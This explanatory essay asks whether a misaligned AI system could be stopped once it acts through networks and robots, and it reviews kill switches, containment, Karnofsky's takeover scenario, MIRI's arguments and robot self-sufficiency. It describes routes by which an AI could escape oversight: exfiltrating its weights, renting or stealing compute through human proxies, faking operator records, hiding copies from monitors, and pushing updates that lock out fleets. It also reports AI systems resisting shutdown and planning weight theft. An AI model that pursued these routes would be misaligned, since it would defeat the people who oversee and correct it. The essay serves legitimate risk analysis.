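# Whether a misaligned AI system could be stopped once it can act through networks and robots

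## What it takes to stop an AI system

Stopping an AI system means ending its actions when the people responsible for it no longer want them to continue. For a program on a single computer, this takes a few seconds. It is more complicated when the system runs in many places at once, acts through networks and machines, and pursues goals its makers did not intend. People who have thought about that case disagree. Some think a network connection alone could make such a system hard to stop, others think robots and fast interfaces would make it harder, and others think people could still cut it off.

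### Misaligned and goal-directed systems

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes two ways this happens. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. A system may also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

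The coin example does not require malice or a mind. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and they leave open whether any AI system is conscious. The word "goal" can likewise describe a pattern in what a system does.

A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome and changes its plan when something blocks it. A conveyor belt with a broken switch keeps running, but it will not look for another power source if it is unplugged. A goal-directed system might treat a lost connection or an impending shutdown as an obstacle, since it can finish few tasks while it is off. Behaviour that prevents or delays a system's shutdown, whatever the reason for it, is called shutdown resistance, and some tests have produced it. The concern is about systems that are both goal-directed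 and misaligned, since a system can be one without the other. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned but easy to withdraw. An agent that works persistently at exactly what its user wanted is goal-directed, but that alone does not make it a problem.

### Where a model runs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on servers they own or rent. The file does nothing until it is loaded into the memory of working chips, so a running copy always depends on particular machines, power, and usually a network connection.

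An AI system may run on many machines. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, the company's Claude models are too large for one chip, and each copy is spread over tens of chips or more. At the time, Anthropic ran them on three makes of chip and offered them through its own service and two outside cloud companies. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's chips to train and run Claude, was adding capacity in Asia and Europe, and sold access through the three largest clouds. So even a model whose weights one company guards closely has no single location. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it. As *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out, a system could therefore run at many more places than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and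 harder to spot.

A model alone only turns input into output. An agent is a model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a robot. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program on the user's computer sends the task over the network to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record of the conversation, and sends the record back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one task.

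With this arrangement, the user can stop an agent by closing the program, or the company that runs the model can stop it by refusing its requests. But if the company refuses, another model could continue the task. Codex sends the whole history with each request, so the record of the task stays on the user's machine, and the user can point the program at any other service that accepts the same format.

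### On-board and remote control

A robot has sensors, a controller and actuators. The sensors, such as cameras or gauges in the joints, measure the robot's surroundings and its own position. The controller is a computer that turns those measurements into commands for the actuators. An actuator is a motor, valve or other part that a computer uses to move something physical. The cycle from measurement to movement repeats many times a second.

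How a robot can be stopped depends largely on where its controller runs. If the controller is inside the robot, the robot can continue its task after someone cuts its link to the outside, until it finishes, runs out of battery or meets a condition that makes its own software halt it. If the controller is on a distant server, cutting the link stops new commands from arriving. The robot then stops if its designers made it halt when commands cease, but a robot that repeats the last command it received would keep moving. In many robots, a remote model picks the task and an on-board computer handles balance and steering. Predicting what cutting the link would do to such a robot requires knowing which decisions each computer makes.

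### The four steps of stopping

To stop any AI system, someone has to notice that something is wrong, someone with authority has to decide to stop it, the command has to reach every running copy or machine, and the system has to end in a safe state. Delays at each step add up, and a failure at any step is enough to leave the system running or cause new harm.

Operators can be slow to notice a problem even when an AI system isn't hiding it. One of the faults that Anthropic described was an ordinary software bug that began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Users complained, but their complaints looked like ordinary feedback, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Colgan and colleagues consider the harder case, in which an AI system conceals its activity or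 gives its operators false records.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) observe in *AI Kill Switches* that the organisation with technical control over a stopping mechanism may not be the one that developed or owns the AI system. Whoever decides to stop the system has to know the source of the problem, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article from September 2026, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argues that companies have an incentive not to use a switch, even when it is trivial to build, because they would lose money and competitive position in a shutdown.

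How hard it is to reach every copy of an AI system depends almost entirely on how far the system has spread. Vermeer thinks that locally "you literally unplug a cable", while cutting a system off globally would be almost impossible. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, makes a similar distinction in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). He says that whoever deployed an agent can deny it the computing power it needs, but if AI had spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, people would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, device by device.

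Even a company changing its own product may need days to roll the change out. Anthropic released a fix for the August fault on 4 September. The fix took until 16 September to reach all of the company's own services and one outside cloud, and the rollout on another cloud was still under way when Anthropic published its account. This is weak evidence of how fast a company could act in an emergency, since engineers test fixes carefully and can switch a service off much faster. But it shows that one organisation's change can reach different platforms at quite different times.

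The safe state differs from system to system. For a chatbot, it may be an error message. But a robot arm that loses power while holding a heavy part may drop it, and a drone cannot simply stop in mid-air. Papernot warns that as hospitals, businesses and public offices rely more on AI, shutting down AI software will also halt more legitimate work.

### A chatbot and a delivery robot

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behaviour to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are an imperfect measure of an answer's quality because they can favour agreeable answers.

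Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because automated tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked the new version. The update went out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear to the company, which had the authority to decide and controlled the service. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which was the safe state. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

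About four days passed between full release and full withdrawal, and it took roughly half of that time to notice the problem. Conditions were favourable because one company was in charge and the model did nothing to keep itself in service.

A different case occurred at Oregon State University in October 2023, when the university received a bomb threat about the small wheeled robots that the company Starship uses to deliver food on campus. These robots mostly steer themselves with on-board computers, but staff elsewhere can take control over a wireless link. According to the TV station KGW, the university warned people at 12:20 p.m. to avoid the robots and not to open them. At around 1 p.m. it announced that the robots were being remotely isolated in a safe location, and at about 1:40 it declared the emergency over. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the isolation came closer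 to an hour after the first warning.

In this case, people learned of the danger from the threat itself. The university's safety officers and the company that operated the robots were both involved in the decision. The robots received the command over a working link and followed it. Switching them off wherever they were would not have been enough, because a robot with a bomb inside is no safer when it stands still in a crowd. The robots had to be away from people. If the link had been down, on-board control could have kept each robot moving towards its customer, and someone would have had to approach it in person. The robots worked normally throughout, so the episode is evidence of how long people and organisations take to act, but not of what it takes to stop a machine that resists.

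### Willingness, reach and force

Some proposals for keeping AI systems stoppable aim to shape the system's own behaviour. For example, a developer might try to train a system to be corrigible, which means it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people in charge.

Containment limits what a system can reach or affect, regardless of its goals. A common form is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. A sandbox may cover only some of the tools a system uses. Bolin notes that the one in Codex covers the command-line tool that comes with the program, while tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

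A kill switch is any mechanism people can use to halt a system. Examples include a power cable, a chip that needs regular permission to run, and the emergency stop on a factory robot, which a button or a sensor can trigger. A kill switch does not need the system's cooperation, but it must work on every machine that matters.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a simple mathematical model in which all three appear. An agent makes a series of attempts at a task. At each attempt it may complete the task, stop of its own accord, or cause an effect outside the limits its operators set, which Bouke calls scope escape. Otherwise it tries again. Let *a* be the chance that it attempts something outside its limits, and *b* the chance that the boundary lets the attempt through. The chance of escape at that attempt is then *e* = *a* ×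 *b*. Let *g* be the chance that the agent stops by itself and *d* the chance that an outside monitor ends the run. If the task is impossible within the limits, the chances stay constant and nobody caps the number of attempts, the probability that the agent eventually escapes is

*e* / (*e* + *g* + *d*).

As an invented example, suppose the agent attempts something forbidden at 10% of steps, the boundary fails against half of those attempts, the agent stops by itself at 5% of steps, and there is no monitor. Then *e* and *g* are both 5%, and the probability of eventual escape is one half. Training that doubles *g*, a better boundary that halves *b*, or a monitor with a 5% chance of ending the run at each step would each reduce that probability to one third. All three together would reduce it to one seventh. If the agent never stops by itself and nobody can halt it, any imperfect boundary eventually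 fails.

Bouke also examined 22 public incident reports, dated from January 2025 to September 2026, in which an AI agent exceeded its limits or tried to. In 13 of them the agent carried on where it could have stopped, and five did not record whether it tried to stop. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed the forbidden effect. The last figure probably understates how well boundaries work, because blocked attempts seldom become public incidents. Still, the reports suggest that escapes have usually needed both a persistent agent and a permissive environment.

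The arithmetic depends on the chances staying constant, which they may not do with a goal-directed system. Bouke notes that what an agent attempts depends partly on what has already been blocked, and that concealment makes a monitor less likely to end the run. An agent that responds to a blocked route by searching for an open one is in effect raising *b* as it goes, so a boundary's success against the first ten attempts may be poor evidence that it will stop the eleventh.

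## The view that a network connection is enough to make a system hard to stop

People who hold this view think a misaligned system would not need robots to get beyond its operators' reach. It could copy itself to other computers, earn or steal money, and pay or persuade people to do what it couldn't do over a network. Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a detailed case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes.

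### Counting the copies

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people consistently build AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He asks only who would win, without arguing that this scenario is likely. He assumes that each system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a developer with enough chips to train one could run a great many copies. Karnofsky, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assumed that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times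 the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky chose these illustrative figures to fit an early arrival, around 2036, and thinks the report's central estimates would give a larger number at a later date. The result also depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times more, the same calculation would give 3 million copies, closer in size to a large army than to a rival civilisation.

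The population would then grow. Karnofsky expects the copies to have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as software engineers and traders. They could use their earnings to buy more chips, and they could research ways to run more copies on the chips they already had. He thinks they could reach billions, with an economy at least as big as the human one. In his main scenario, though, companies create most of this population openly because it is profitable, so somebody knows where most of the 300 million copies are.

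### Somewhere safe to run

If the copies caused trouble, people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, and in an appendix he describes how they might work around this.

Suppose companies have put AI systems to work throughout the economy, perhaps including robots and military drones. The systems mostly behave well, because an isolated rebellion would fail. If their intentions became obvious too early, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. So the systems first need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and make plans undisturbed. They could recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have those people rent servers and buy land in their own names. The systems might also exploit security holes at the company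 that runs them and fake its records, so that the servers seem to be doing the company's work.

A headquarters could pay for its own expansion and split into several sites, some hidden. Karnofsky compares it to a small country that larger ones hesitate to attack. The headquarters might have weapons and human allies, and outsiders might know it was doing something wrong without knowing how serious the threat was.

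He also considers a more cautious world, in which people run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available computers. He thinks this could be more dangerous in many ways, because one escaped system would face little competition for server space. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit a few people and start making money. To an outsider this might look like a small firm renting servers for its trading strategies.

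Karnofsky's own numbers imply a limit on how many copies could be hidden. Running 300 million copies at once would take 3 × 10^22 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second and draws about 700 watts. Even at full capacity, running them all would take 30 million of these chips and 21 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but nobody could keep a site of that size secret. A headquarters of 10,000 copies would need only about 1,000 chips and less than a megawatt, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Hiding thousands of copies is therefore much more plausible than hiding hundreds of millions, but the equivalent of a few thousand skilled workers would have to accomplish a lot before they threatened everyone else.

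### Acting without a body

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would be right to worry about those people, and so we should worry about a large population of AI systems too.

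This comparison helps show how serious harm could pass through a network. It is less useful for judging whether AI systems could be shut down, because people on another planet would have their own power stations, whereas the AI systems would run on electricity and chips that people control, at least until they secured some of their own. Even then, they would need people to repair the machines, unless they had become what Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, which can maintain and reproduce itself without human labour.

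Hiring people for small physical jobs is already easy. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes Rentahuman.ai, a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks and pay them in digital currency. Its founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours. One advertised job paid $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it. The Decoder thinks the site is probably a joke, and someone who will hold a sign for $100 might not lease a warehouse for a stranger. But a helper doesn't have to know that the client is an AI system, and many legitimate businesses hire people they never meet.

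### Systems more capable than people

The Spectator points out that a system that has to bribe or frighten people is still vulnerable, because they could shut it down. The systems Karnofsky describes would be in that position for some time. Others who think a network connection is enough to make a system hard to stop expect a far more capable system, which would depend less on people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential account in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one of its chapters, lists four phases. First, researchers build an early system that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. Second, the system does most of that work, and its abilities rise very quickly. Third, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping from human control. Fourth, it acts openly.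 By then it may have what Bostrom calls superpowers, which are abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and making money that substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined. If a system has such abilities, it nearly follows that it would be hard to stop, because the rest of the world includes everyone who might try to contain it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a system will exist and whether people would stop it earlier.

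Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that a smarter-than-human system would hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. The motive, according to MIRI's *The Problem*, is that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on.

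The book illustrates this with a story about an invented system called Sable. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, Sable gets past its safety measures, secretly steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. Kraus objects that each obstacle in the story is also a chance for people to intervene. For example, tighter security could prevent the theft of the weights, and Sable's habit of thinking in a language its makers can't read could have prompted an investigation.

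A much less capable system might also spread. In *A Mutating AI Powered Virus*, the programmer geohot (2026) imagines a small model from Qwen, a Chinese model family, running on a hacked laptop in a coffee shop. It finds passwords and saved credit card numbers, and uses the owner's identity to enter a company network. There it finds cloud computing accounts and uses them to run a larger Qwen model at the company's expense. The larger model recruits others through covert posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The scenario is fictional and untested, and any step could fail, but it doesn't require stealing a secret model because Qwen's weights are already public.

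### How long copying takes

Copying a system to servers its developer doesn't control makes it harder to stop, because the developer can refuse only the requests sent to copies on its own servers.

The time needed to send a model is its size in bits divided by the connection's speed. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, is 8 × 10^12 bits if each parameter takes up one byte.

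| Connection speed | One trillion parameters | Eight billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 64 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 1.8 hours |

Each site that receives the file can send it on. If every site had a connection fast enough to transfer the file in 2.2 hours, the number of sites with a copy could double ten times in 22 hours, from one to 1,024.

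Finding every copy also gets harder as they multiply. Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of finding and stopping any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all *n* copies is 0.95^*n*, or about 36% for 20 copies and 8% for 50. In practice the chances would not be independent. Finding one copy could lead investigators to others that shared its bank account or exchanged messages with it, while one good hiding method could protect them all.

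The table covers only the transfer. A web browser does not give an agent access to its own weights. The agent would have to break into the servers where its developer stores them, unless it already had access through its work on those servers. A fast transfer of a terabyte might also set off an alarm, and a slow one would leave more time for somebody to notice.

The receiving site also needs chips with enough memory to hold the model's weights. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs eight of them, the number in one standard server. Some models, such as Anthropic's Claude, need more. These chips are expensive, and developers compete for them in bulk, but eight are easy to overlook when a single developer may use more than a million. People can rent these servers by the hour, usually without appearing in person.

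A cloud company knows where each rented chip is and which account pays for it, and can switch the machine off almost at once. But it often does not know what the customer is computing. A copy of the AI system running on rented chips would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary customers, but easy to stop once someone had identified the account. Chips in a private building leave fewer records, though someone still has to buy them and supply the power.

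### Staying unnoticed

An escaped copy has to avoid detection while people could still stop it. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast models could continuously read a more capable system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. This monitoring would cover the developer's own copies best, so it would be most useful before an escape.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people may see warning signs and explain them away. On their page about pulling the plug, they write that companies have observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights "with some regularity", and each time found a reason to dismiss it, such as that the system was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too artificial. Those reasons may often have been correct, but a company that accepts them every time could miss the time they are wrong. Karnofsky also expects warning signs. He compares a takeover to a civil war,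 in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

MIRI adds that a superintelligent system could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would need to work. Yet each attempt is another chance to be caught, and exposing one could lead investigators to the rest. MIRI's argument therefore depends on the system being much better at hiding its attempts than people are at finding them. A system may not need to hide if people depend on it, and MIRI expects a superintelligent system to make itself "indispensable or undetectable". *Un-unpluggability*, an essay that grew out of a meeting at the British foreign ministry, likewise argues that how hard something is to unplug depends on its relation to society, not only on the system itself.

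### Paying for chips

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, eight chips cost about $210,000 a year. Several agents could share them, since one server can handle many requests at once. A system with the skills Karnofsky assumes could probably earn that much, and he thinks it could sign contracts digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. A system that could not hold a skilled job would have to steal. Theft leads to complaints and unexpected bills, so geohot's virus might lose access to its larger model as soon as someone at the company questioned the charge.

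An escaped copy would find it harder to pay for growth than for survival, because its developer would start with the same model and vastly more chips, and could offer the same work to the same customers. The copy might avoid this competition through crime, or by doing work that its developer refuses to do, but Karnofsky does not show that it would outgrow its competitors.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, a rogue state would provide the chips, so the system would not have to pay for them. But the government that owned the data centre could unplug the system, so it would still depend on its operators. Their alternative is for the system to run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers, which would avoid that dependence. A copy a hundredth of the size would take up ten gigabytes and fit on a good gaming computer. Today's small models are much less capable than the largest ones, so the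 system would have to find a more efficient design for this to work.

### Agreement between copies

Karnofsky assumes that the systems cooperate, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their supplement, describes any number of instances as "pieces of the same AI" if they work towards the same end. Sable is an extreme case. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages from the book in which Sable runs on 200,000 chips that resemble brains "sharing memories and what they learn". In its video retelling, AI in Context replaced this single mind with many separate copies because today's systems work that way.

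Separate copies might cooperate less reliably. They have the same weights, but different users give them different instructions. A copy that a company uses as a monitor might report an escaped one. If the unintended goal came from training and was the same in every conversation, the copies would have a reason to work together. If it arose from one user's instructions or one long task, most other copies would not share it.

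Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs with different goals might make deals by inspecting each other's minds for honesty, or by jointly building a successor that represents both sides. They argue that people could not join such deals because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a trap. This is conjecture about systems that do not exist yet. Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents could help people stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

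Their reply is a persuasive warning against relying on hostile systems to disagree, but it does not show that the systems would agree. Karnofsky's argument depends more on agreement than Yudkowsky and Soares's does. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single system might gain such a large lead that it needed no partners. The systems Karnofsky describes are only as capable as people, so their advantage comes from numbers, and they lose much of it if most of the copies keep working for their owners.

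## The view that robots and fast interfaces make stopping harder

An AI system that acts only through a network still relies on people for electricity, repairs and all other physical work. Some researchers think robots would reduce that reliance, and fast interfaces would leave people less time to stop the system by withdrawing their support. A fast interface here means a digital channel that lets a system issue commands without waiting for a person to type, click or approve them.

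The argument is that machines could make an AI system harder to stop in five ways. They could maintain the system, defend its hardware, act before people respond, act in large numbers on orders from one source, and do work that people depend on too much to interrupt. Any of these could be true without the others. Switching off software that schedules a hospital's operations may disrupt care even though the software controls no robots, and a robot that can swap a server's cables can't necessarily keep a technician away from the server.

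*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model gains when engineers connect it to sensors and actuators. The model also keeps its weaknesses, so a false belief, or a prompt that tricks it into breaking its rules, could cause a dangerous movement rather than just a bad answer.

### Running without technicians

People could stop an AI system by cutting its power, which works almost at once, or by refusing to repair and replace its machines, which takes much longer. According to the research group AI Impacts, data centres depend on people to run power plants and make spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years. Each step in making new ones involves a handful of key firms, spread across the world, whose engineers learn much of their craft on the job. An AI system that killed everyone today would therefore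 soon stop running.

Robots would have to take over much of this chain to remove the dependence entirely. In a January 2026 post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had. An AI model that could run a power station would fail this test if people still did all the work there and no robots stood ready to replace them.

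A system could avoid shutdown without passing the test of full self-sufficiency. With its own power supply, some spare parts and a few robots, it might last for years on the chips it had and use that time to find a way to get more. A fully self-sufficient population of systems could keep running even if people refused to work for it. But it would still be vulnerable to attack, and would stop if people managed to cut its power.

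Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, based on how many people a population of AI systems would still need and how much those people would have to know. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk, she imagines a thousand people doing unskilled physical work with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI system directs them. Millions of robots would do the rest. Lee agrees that AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because a mine in Chile whose robots can do 99% of the work would still need someone there for the rest. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

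Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, expects superintelligent systems to build a robot economy within months, and suggests that workers coached by AI could be an intermediate step. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview, he imagines car factories switching to making robots, as factories switched to making weapons in wartime, while AI systems in a data centre guide the machines that weld and assemble the robots.

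The number of people needed to keep an AI system running matters because each of them could refuse to work. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions, and says that once the figure falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep one going. But most of those tens of millions also serve everybody else, so their number offers less protection than it seems to. A power station's staff, for example, can't strike against one data centre without cutting power to the town around it. People would have to single out the system's own sites, and a few engineers who control the right power lines could do more to shut those down than millions of workers elsewhere.

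### Guarding, moving and rebuilding the hardware

Robots already patrol data centres. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports rising demand from AI firms for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that costs $175,000 to $300,000. Spot finds its own way around a site, records video and alerts people to intruders, but does not fight them. A misaligned system that gained access to such robots could see technicians coming or suppress an alarm. It could not stop a utility from disconnecting the site at a substation several miles away, though backup generators would keep the servers running until their fuel ran out.

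Maintenance robots might matter more than guards. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), Meta is testing machines that swap network cables, restart servers and cut power to equipment, so far slowly and under supervision. As long as the company controls these robots, they give it another way to switch off a server remotely. If Meta came to rely on them, moved its technicians elsewhere and then lost control of the robots, nobody on site could cut the power. Keeping a few people there with keys to the electrical room would largely solve this problem.

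Machines could also carry the hardware away. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips weighs about as much as two adults and draws around 10 kilowatts at full load. A van with a 100-kilowatt-hour battery could run it for roughly ten hours, not counting the power for cooling. A mobile phone connection would be enough to exchange text with it. A single mobile copy of the AI system is therefore physically plausible. A data centre with thousands of such servers can't move, because it needs a fixed power supply and cooling plant.

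Rebuilding takes longer still. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Damon Binder (2026) uses American data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He concludes that its physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. At one doubling a year, an automated economy that lost half its machines would need a year to replace them, and one that lost three quarters would need two. Growth at that rate would matter in a long conflict in which people kept missing some of the factories, but it would be little help to a system whose operators switched off everything in an afternoon.

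Armed machines would be a more serious defence than any of these. *Embodied AI* (2025) notes that lethal AI-controlled drones were already in use, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. If a misaligned system controlled weapons near its servers, people trying to reach the servers could be killed. Governments could still attack from a distance, so the system would also need a defence against missiles.

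### Acting faster than people respond

Half an hour is a fairly quick human response time, and isolating the delivery robots in the Oregon bomb threat took longer. In half an hour, an agent that acts once a second takes 1,800 actions, and a thousand such agents take 1.8 million.

The number of actions AI agents can take before people respond is the number of agents, times how often each one acts, times how long the response takes. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past the system's limits, one agent acting once per second would have about a 1.8% chance of doing so in half an hour. A thousand such agents would be expected to do it about 18 times. This probably overstates the advantage of having many agents, because copies of one model tend to try the same things, and repeating a failed attempt adds little.

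Many tasks also have steps that must follow one another. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, a thousand agents can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. Networks and hardware impose other limits. Copying a large model to another site can take hours however fast the system runs, and a sidewalk delivery robot that drives at four miles an hour gets only two miles in half an hour. An AI system can change passwords in milliseconds, but it can move crates only as fast as a robot's motors allow, so the argument overstates how much speed helps a system that acts through robots.

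People can also automate monitoring and shutdown. If a thousand agents each act once a second, a monitor that halts them all within a second of the first bad sign would let through about 1,000 actions instead of 1.8 million. But the agents would take 86 million actions a day, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million would halt the whole system 86 times a day. Its operators would soon make it less sensitive or have a person check each alarm first, which would bring back the delay.

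### One command for many machines

A system that relied on human helpers would have to pay, persuade or threaten each of them, whereas one command could change the behaviour of all robots that share a control link or a source of software updates. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, warns that compromised control software can alter what a robot physically does. False signals to a robot's sensors can also mislead the software that makes its decisions.

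In August 2026, CNews' *Робособаки выйдут на патрулирование Москвы* reported that Moscow would test a system for coordinating several robot dogs as they patrol infrastructure sites. Such a system is useful because it lets one operator manage a group of machines, but anyone else who gained control of it could manage them too.

A misaligned model might not need to break into robots to control them. If many manufacturers used the same model to choose their robots' actions, an unintended goal that arose in its training would already be present in all those robots. *Embodied AI* similarly notes that robots built on language models are vulnerable to the tricks that make those models ignore their rules. A trick that works on one robot may work on every other robot with the same model.

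The same link lets the operator halt the whole fleet, so whoever controls the link has the advantage. Manufacturers can make each robot reject updates that lack the company's digital signature. This check would not stop an AI system that already has legitimate access to the signing process, for instance because it writes and releases the company's software. Such a system could send an update that makes the robots ignore all later commands. People would then have to stop robots with on-board controllers one at a time, which would be harder with a larger fleet.

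### When switching off does harm

Papernot warns that shutting down AI software will increasingly halt legitimate work, and this is even more true of machines that drive ambulances or balance a power grid. The people in charge have to weigh the harm the system might do against the harm of stopping it. In the simplest case, they should stop it if the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would then do, is greater than the harm of stopping it.

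If the feared harm would cost $1 billion and stopping the system costs $10 million, a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify stopping it. If hospitals and trains have come to depend on the system and stopping it costs $500 million, the chance has to reach 50%. Even if the system itself is the same in both cases, the people responsible would wait for far stronger evidence in the second, giving a system that hides its intentions more time to act.

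*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, argues that managing loss of control requires studying the environment in which people deploy a system and their ability to intervene there, as well as the AI itself. A hospital that keeps enough trained staff to run its wards by hand for a week makes its AI system easier to stop without changing the code. So does a railway that can switch to another supplier's software. These arrangements cost money every year and look wasteful until something goes wrong.

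Dependence on a system can make it hard to stop even if the system isn't hostile and no robots are involved. Banks and airlines already depend on software that they can't easily switch off. Robots would extend the problem to physical work, and would make it worse if the people who used to do that work had changed jobs and lost the skill.

### Whether a takeover requires robots

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the stronger claim that an AI system needs machines that can keep it running if it is to survive in a world without people. Without robots, according to the post, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule over people by making them serve it.

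The post then explains why building those machines would be dangerous for the system. People would see ordinary factories and robots being built and attack them before they were finished. Until then, the system would depend on the electrical grid and a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or switch off. Rival AI systems might also catch up. Microscopic machines that copy themselves would avoid these problems because a system could build them quickly and in secret, but nobody knows whether such machines are possible. The post therefore offers a scenario without them, in which an AI system takes control of one country through human figureheads, spends about a year building robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world.

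The year of building is the weakest part of that scenario. The post says that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, probably underground, and that hiding it could be difficult. A secret economy of that size is hard to believe. Even a much smaller one would need chip factories, which depend on equipment from firms in several countries.

AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. An AI system that wanted to survive without people would have to practise first, or it would be risking its future on untested skills. People may find it hard to tell whether a very capable system is lying about its goals, but they would much more easily notice it manufacturing chips or maintaining its own power grid.

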